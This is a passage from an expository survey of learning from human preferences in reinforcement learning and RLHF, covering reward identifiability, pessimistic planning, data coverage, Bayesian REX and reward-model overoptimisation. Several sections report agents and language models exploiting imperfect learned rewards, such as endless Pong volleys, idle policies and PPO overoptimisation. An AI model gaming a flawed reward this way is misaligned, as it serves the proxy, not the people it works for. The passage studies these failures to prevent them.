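As L increases, the first term grows and the second shrinks. In an experiment with a simulated cheetah, the best segment length increased with N, as the bound suggests.

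When episodes were longest, SP3O with at least one of three segment lengths beat three other methods that learn without a reward model on three simulated robots. SP3O also trained a language model to write less toxic text, doing better than a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training and about as well as P3O, the method it extends. When passages were longer, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while the other two methods slowed down.

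None of these tests involved human forecasts. In the robot experiments, the simulated evaluator used the rewards that actually followed each clip. In the language experiment, a program compared the toxicity of individual sentences and ignored what came next. The method also needs many answers. The robot experiments, with 1,000-step episodes and 50-step segments, used 4.5 million answers (100 rounds of 900 pairs, with 50 answers per pair). The researchers acknowledge that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get, and suggest using AI evaluators or a learned preference model.

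### What a reward function is still good for

An advantage function combines what people want with how the environment works, so it can become wrong when the environment changes. At the junction, the short road was worth 45 and the long road 44. Suppose roadworks add four plain moves to the short road, making it worth 41. The advantages fitted before the roadworks are still 0 for the first move on the short road and −1 for the long road, so the van takes the slower route. With a reward function, value iteration on the new map would show that the long road is now better. A policy learned with CPL has the same problem as the advantage function, because its log-probabilities are advantages.

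Knox and colleagues mention this as a reason to learn reward functions for language models too. A chatbot's environment includes its users, who may start to respond differently. But learning a reward function under the regret model brings back the problem that the policy set was meant to solve.

Policies can still be reused when only the goal changes. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) studied people who have different goals but share safety rules. They used a variant of CPL to learn a range of policies from these people's preferences, then trained a second policy to choose among them in a new task. Across six simulated environments, this led to 98% fewer safety violations than training on the new task's reward alone. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a method that knew the safety rules scores 1, it scored 0.92. Fitting a reward function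 to the crowd's preferences and giving it equal weight with the new task's reward led to 95% fewer violations and a score of 0.82. Lin and Brown show that such a reward function can also reflect the goals of whichever people contributed the most data. The way the environment responded to actions did not change in these tests, so they don't show how well the policies would work if it did.

A learned reward function may not carry over to other environments, either. If the optimal advantages serve as rewards, V* is zero and the advantages stay the same, so every segment has the same regret as under the true reward. A learner therefore cannot tell the true reward function from its advantage function using regret-based preferences from one environment, however many answers people give. On the delivery grid, the reward is built from six features, such as brick moves and sheep, and each has the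 same weight wherever it appears. This rules out most tables of advantages and lets the learned reward work on other maps. Without features like these, a developer has much less reason to learn a reward function instead of a policy.

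## When the compared behaviour comes from a fixed set of policies

Reward features carry over to new maps only if people's answers show how much weight each feature should get. When a handful of behaviour policies produced all the clips, some weights may have no effect on any answer, and arbitrary details of the fitting procedure then determine them. Adding policies to fill gaps in the set used to estimate values does not fix this, because the algorithm lacks information about what people want.

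### Weights that no answer depends on

Suppose people judge by partial return and the reward is a weighted sum of features. Write Φ(σ) for the total of each feature over a segment σ, and w for the weights. The partial return is w · Φ(σ), so

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · [Φ(σ₁) − Φ(σ₂)]))

The weights affect the probabilities only through their product with the difference in brackets. If a feature has the same total in both segments of every pair, its weight drops out of every probability, so all possible values of that weight fit the data equally well.

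For example, a robot has to get a parcel from a van to a doorstep. The two features are minutes taken and parcels broken, with true weights of −1 and −30. One behaviour policy carries the parcel along a short path, another along a long one, and neither ever breaks a parcel. The robot could also throw the parcel over the fence, but no clip shows this.

| Policy | Minutes | Broken parcels | True return | Return with a damage weight of 0 | Return with a damage weight of +30 |
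|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Long path | 5 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Throw | 1 | 1 | −31 | −1 | 29 |

People choose the short path over the long one 88% of the time. With unlimited answers, the algorithm learns the exact weight for minutes but nothing about the weight for damage. If the optimiser starts every weight at zero, the damage weight stays there, because changing it doesn't affect the loss. A penalty on large weights, which developers often add to prevent overfitting, also pushes it toward zero. With a weight of zero, breaking a parcel doesn't lower the learned reward, so a robot trained on this reward throws the parcel and gets a true return of −31 instead of −3.

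Even a million more comparisons of the two paths would not help, but a single comparison of throwing with the short path would help a lot. Under the true weights, a person is practically certain to choose the short path. With a damage weight of zero, the probability is only 0.12, so that one choice favours the true weight over zero by a factor of about eight.

Comparisons also can't separate the values of two features that always occur together. Suppose the long path always crosses a flower bed and the short one never does. The answers then reveal only the combined penalty for two extra minutes and one trampled flower bed. If that penalty is 4, it might be 2 per minute and 0 for the flower bed, or 1 per minute and 2 for the flower bed. A new route that saves one minute by crossing the flower bed is worth taking only under the first set of values.

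The regret model only partly solves this problem. On the five-cell street, a preference for driving right counted against a reward of +60 for hitting the sheep, even though no clip showed a sheep. But delivery is the best plan from every cell for any reward below 48, so +40 fits that preference as well as −50 does. A van trained on +40 would behave well on this street but might turn towards the sheep on a longer one where the destination is twenty moves away.

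### Why more answers may not help

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turned this problem into a theorem. They assume a linear reward with d known features and people who follow the logistic formula. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the feature differences of the n compared pairs, w* the true weights and ŵ the weights that make the observed answers most probable. They measure the error of the fit by

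error on the data = the root mean square of (ŵ − w*) · xᵢ over the n pairs

and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ)) / n). Four times as many answers therefore halve the bound. In the parcel example, this error goes to zero while the damage weight remains wrong by 30, because damage adds nothing to any xᵢ.

They then construct a problem with four actions in which the fitted weights ŵ lead to a bad choice. For every n above 1, the action that looks best under ŵ has an expected reward at least 0.1 below that of the best action. So a low error in predicting people's answers does not guarantee a good policy.

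What matters is whether the data cover the policy one wants to learn. In the linear case, Zhu and colleagues measure this by comparing the policy with some reference behaviour. Let Φ_π be the expected feature totals of policy π and v those of the reference, and let Σ be the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, a matrix that records how the compared pairs differed. The uncertainty about π is

u(π) = √((Φ_π − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (Φ_π − v))

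where λ is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. This is small if π differs from the reference in ways that the compared pairs often differed too, and large otherwise. The reference is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences. If the robot rings the doorbell exactly once on every trip, nobody's answers show what ringing is worth, but that uncertainty cancels when one trip is subtracted from another.

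### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A pessimistic algorithm keeps every set of weights that is consistent with the answers, within a margin for noise. It scores each policy by the lowest return that any of these weights gives it, relative to the reference, and chooses the policy with the highest score. With linear rewards, the minimum has a simple form:

pessimistic score(π) = ŵ · (Φ_π − v) − β u(π)

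The number β sets the margin, which shrinks as answers accumulate but also depends on λ and on how large the weights could be.

In the parcel example, take the short path as the reference, with λ = 0.01, β = 3 and a fitted damage weight of 0. The short path scores 0. The long path is 2 minutes slower and has an uncertainty of about 1, so it scores about −2 − 3 = −5. Throwing is 2 minutes faster but has an uncertainty of about 10, so it scores about 2 − 30 = −28. The robot therefore carries the parcel along the short path, although the algorithm has not learned the damage weight.

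Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy falls short of any policy π by at most β u(π), up to a constant, so the data need to cover only one good policy. In their four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the gap for maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, never falls below 0.1. They also show that in the hardest cases no method can improve on the pessimistic bound by more than a constant factor.

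Pessimism can also discourage harmless behaviour. If the robot could use a trolley that no clip shows, the algorithm would penalise using it as heavily as throwing. Pessimism also depends on having the right features. If the features left out broken parcels, throwing would look like an ordinary one-minute trip. The uncertainty about its value would be small, and with enough answers the penalty would disappear, so the robot would throw the parcel.

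Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to rewards that are not linear, and even to rewards that depend on a whole episode at once. Their algorithm keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best one. Their measure of coverage is the largest value, over all reward functions r under consideration, of

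(error of r in comparing the target policy with the reference) / (root mean square error of r on the compared pairs)

If some r fits the compared pairs perfectly but misjudges the target policy, as happens with throwing, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee gives no useful bound. If the target is the reference itself, the ratio is zero. So if the reference is one of the behaviour policies, the learned policy is, with high probability, at least as good as that policy, provided the true reward is among the functions considered. Finding the exact pessimistic policy is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation that turns the constraint on r into a penalty.

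### Covering each step is not enough

When people compare whole episodes, their preferences can be too little to identify the best plan, even if the clips show every useful action. Suppose a robot first chooses between gravel and lawn, then between the front door and the back door. Half the clips show gravel and the back door, the other half show lawn and the front door, and people are indifferent between them. This would happen if gravel were better than lawn by 5 and the front door were better than the back door by 5, but also if gravel and the front door were each worse by 5. The best trip is gravel and the front door in the first case, and lawn and the back door in the second.

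Zhan and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. Even if every step has its own reward and the data cover individual steps well, no number of comparisons between episodes is guaranteed to lead to a good policy. Coverage of whole episodes is enough, but it is much harder to get. If the target policy takes each of its actions twice as often as the behaviour policies do, over ten steps it can produce an episode 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as often.

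Comparing individual actions avoids this problem. Zhan and colleagues also study the case where people compare two actions in the same state by their optimal advantages, as the regret model assumes. Here the data need to cover only individual states and actions, and the number of answers required depends on the size of the advantages, which can be far smaller than total rewards. The algorithm fits the advantages directly and needs no pessimism. It still needs clips from the states that the optimal policy visits, with comparisons that include every action in those states.

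### Labels from a beginner

Christiano and colleagues saw the practical effect in a 2017 experiment in which they asked all the questions at the beginning, when the clips came from an untrained agent, instead of throughout training. They used 700 computer-generated labels for each simulated robot task, averaging the results over five runs, and 5,500 for each Atari game, averaging over three.

Agents trained on these early labels did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. A beginner loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence about losing and very little about winning.

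Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns. Their experiment supports this for clips from an untrained agent, which show a very narrow range of behaviour. It is weaker evidence against using a fixed dataset that includes skilled, mediocre and bad play.

### When a second agent learns from the same reward

Comparisons collected throughout training can also leave gaps. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) collected comparisons of clips from an agent as it trained, then froze the learned reward and used it to train a new agent from scratch. They call the first agent the sampler and the new one the relearner. If the learned reward described the task correctly, the relearner should do about as well as the sampler.

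They tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 2,000 computer-labelled comparisons of 50-step segments. They varied only the sampler's total training, from 1 million to 8 million steps, divided into 50 rounds with comparisons in each. For each setting they learned ten reward functions and trained five relearners on each. Training the sampler for longer improved its performance but worsened that of the relearners.

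The likely reason is that a sampler that trains for 160,000 steps between rounds improves quickly, so most of its clips show fast running and few show a clumsy robot starting to move. A sampler that trains for 20,000 steps per round improves slowly, so its clips cover every stage. The reward function learned from the fast sampler's clips was accurate enough for an agent that already ran well, but not for training an agent that was just starting to learn. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the effect did not appear when they repeated the experiment on a 10 × 10 grid.

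A second experiment used a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms, with a reward for staying in one of them. The sampler seldom visited the other room, so the comparisons contained little information about it, and the neural network assigned high rewards to some cells there without evidence. Some relearners pursued these false rewards and earned almost no real reward. McKinney and colleagues then averaged five networks, each fitted to a different random resample of the data. The networks made different mistakes in that room, so averaging reduced the false rewards, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The sampler performed about the same with one network or five, so testing it alone would not have revealed the difference.

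These tasks are small and have simple rewards, and averaging networks may not be enough in larger ones. But the results show that the coverage needed depends on which agent will use the reward. Clips from a skilled policy may be enough to keep that policy performing well, but not enough for an agent that has to learn the task from scratch.

### Scoring policies under many plausible rewards

If the answers leave several reward functions open, one can check how a given policy would do under each of them before using it. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, did this for Atari games with a method called Bayesian REX. It works as follows:

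1. Train a network on recorded games to describe each screen with 64 features, then freeze it.
2. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features and that people judge by partial return.
3. Draw many sets of weights at random, with those that fit the preferences better appearing more often.
4. Play some games with the policy to be judged and average its feature totals.
5. Multiply these totals by each set of weights, which gives a whole distribution of predicted returns.

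The fourth and fifth steps use the same arithmetic as successor features. The third is fast because partial return can be computed without optimal values. With 66 preferences, drawing 100,000 sets of weights took about five minutes on a laptop. An older Bayesian method that needs optimal values would have required more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for a single draw.

Brown and colleagues looked at the mean of each distribution and at its 5th percentile, a cautious estimate that 95% of the sampled rewards exceed. In the shooting game Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing had a mean prediction of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best normal policy. It survived for nearly 100,000 steps, and the average sampled reward was slightly positive on each of them. Choosing by the mean would have favoured this policy, but its 5th percentile was −1,557, because a slightly negative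 reward per step also adds up over such a long game.

The results for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, were less reassuring. Policies A to D are the same agent at successive stages of training on the true score. The original preferences came from a ranking of 12 recorded games, the best of which scored only 32.

| Policy | True score | Mean prediction | 5th percentile | Mean after two more rankings | 5th percentile after two more rankings |
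|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

With the original preferences, a cautious developer would have picked policy D, which scores 41, and rejected the policy that scores 401. The recorded games never reached the upper layers of bricks, so the data could not rule out that hitting them was bad. Ranking by the 5th percentile also put the policy that never releases the ball above policy A.

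Brown and colleagues then added one game from each of the last two policies, ranked the first as better than all 12 original games and the second as worse, and drew new weights. Both the means and the 5th percentiles now put all six policies in the right order, which more comparisons of mediocre play could not achieve. The rankings followed the true score, so people might have needed more than two added games, but the example shows the value of including the policy one intends to use in the comparisons.

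### Language models that move away from their training data

The same problem occurs on a larger scale with language models. People usually compare answers written by an early version of the model or by a pool of other models. The developer then trains the language model to score well under the fitted reward model, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. As training proceeds, the language model's answers become less like the ones people compared.

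The usual precaution is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

training reward = score from the reward model − c × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Zhu and colleagues note that their theory gives a reason for such penalties, because a policy that stays close to the starting model also stays close to the data. The penalties are a rough form of pessimism, since they discourage all unfamiliar answers, including those whose quality can be estimated from the comparisons. Another kind of restraint is to stop optimising early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments on a wide range of small tasks in which true performance often rose at first and then fell as an agent optimised an imperfect reward, and it derives a rule for stopping before the fall.

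*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the standard procedure may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited comparisons in a static dataset. A reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly has to make some errors, and training puts them on responses that the original model seldom produces but the new model may produce often.

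The proposed remedy is importance weighting, which gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current model is more likely to write than the old model was. If the current model is ten times as likely as the old one to write each of the two answers in a pair, that pair counts 100 times as much. The developer retrains the reward model with these weights, continues training the language model, and repeats. This reduces the need for new labels, but a few pairs can dominate the fit, and weighting can't make up for answers the old model never wrote.

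*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also updates the reward model during PPO, adapting it to the current model's answers. In its experiment, training was faster and results on a separate test set were better than with a fixed reward model. Both methods aim to make old opinions apply to new text. That should work when the new answers differ mainly in style, and less well when they raise an issue nobody has given an opinion on.

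### High scores on a fixed benchmark

A benchmark for reward models also uses a fixed pool of answers, so a high score can be misleading. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, using answers from 20 language models and some from people. On most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The best model listed scored 84%, compared with 25% for guessing.

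These scores predicted success well when developers used the reward model for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. They predicted PPO results less well. If the reward model came from a different line of base models than the language model being trained, PPO results could be much worse, even when the reward model had a high score. Malik and colleagues therefore advise against simply choosing the model with the highest benchmark score.

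Coverage may partly explain the difference. Best-of-N sampling can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the original policy, so with N = 16 the new policy stays fairly close to the original. PPO is limited only by the penalty, and can make a rare kind of answer thousands of times as likely. But Malik and colleagues' finding concerns both the origin of the reward model and the answers it learned from, so it does not isolate the effect of coverage.

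*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and compares its rankings with results after training. For PPO, the rank correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks. For best-of-N it was 0.26, so best-of-N did not have the advantage here that it had in *RewardBench 2*. All the correlations are multiples of 1/35, as we would expect if only six reward models were compared. With so few, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

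### How much fresh comparisons help

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the current model's answers, train a new reward model and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The language model had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human judges and also measured true performance. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most of the experiments with eight random seeds.

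Over the rounds, the reward models became harder to exploit and true performance rose, although for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Some exploitation remained after the fourth whatever the researchers did. Two choices made a large difference:

- **Which comparisons to use.** Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a sample of constant size.
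- **Where to restart.** Going back to the original fine-tuned model at the start of each round was reliable. Continuing from the latest model often failed, because it could not unlearn bad habits from earlier rounds.

The benefit of keeping old comparisons fits what McKinney and colleagues found with the running robot. A model retrained from the beginning produces ordinary answers before good ones, so its reward model has to be accurate about both. However, the combined dataset also had four times as many comparisons by the last round, so some of its advantage may come from quantity. Measuring the effect of fresh comparisons alone would require a test with 4,000 comparisons of the original model's answers.

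The penalty for leaving the starting model was also very weak in these experiments, with c = 0.0001. An answer that became 22,000 times as likely would lose only 0.001 points. A developer who uses a stronger penalty would probably see less exploitation in the first round, and so gain less from later rounds.

An agent can learn from comparisons in which only one episode is new and the other comes from a fixed reference policy, such as an approved older model. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse this setting in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. With K episodes and M judges, they prove that the total return lost during learning grows roughly as √(K/M) + ω, where ω limits how far each judge's choice probabilities deviate from ideal ones, summed over all episodes. If ω stays fixed as K grows, the average loss per episode approaches zero.

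The agent in this analysis is optimistic, meaning that it plans for the best plausible reward instead of the worst, because the judges can mark down an episode that contains a mistake. An optimistic parcel robot would throw a parcel once, learn from the judges that this was wrong, and stop. This works well in a simulator or with draft answers that only paid judges will read. When the mistake itself does the harm, new comparisons have to come from a source other than trial and error, such as a simulation of the throw.

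### When static comparisons are enough

A fixed dataset can work well if its behaviour is varied enough. In Knox and colleagues' delivery task, segments from all over the grid were enough to learn near-optimal driving, while FB-PbRL failed in the corner of the maze that its recordings rarely covered.

A dataset doesn't have to show the desired behaviour from start to finish, either. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes a method that takes all its clips from existing recordings. It learns a distribution over reward functions, uses that to choose which clips to ask about, and then trains a policy on the recordings without new interaction. On a selected set of control tasks, the agents could learn behaviour that no recording explicitly showed. Recordings of left turns and right turns, for instance, may contain everything needed for a figure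 of eight. The choice of questions matters because people can label only a small part of a large dataset. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about pairs whose feature differences are poorly covered by earlier comparisons. In the parcel example, this would mean asking about a clip of throwing, if one existed.

For language models, best-of-N sampling is the clearest case where a static reward model can be enough, because it keeps the policy near its starting point. Direct methods such as DPO can also learn from a fixed set of comparisons, and Malik and colleagues note reports that these simpler methods often work better than training against a reward model. Those results don't show that the comparisons covered everything that mattered. DPO has no separate reward model for the language model to exploit, but its training data contain just as little information about kinds of answers that nobody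 compared.
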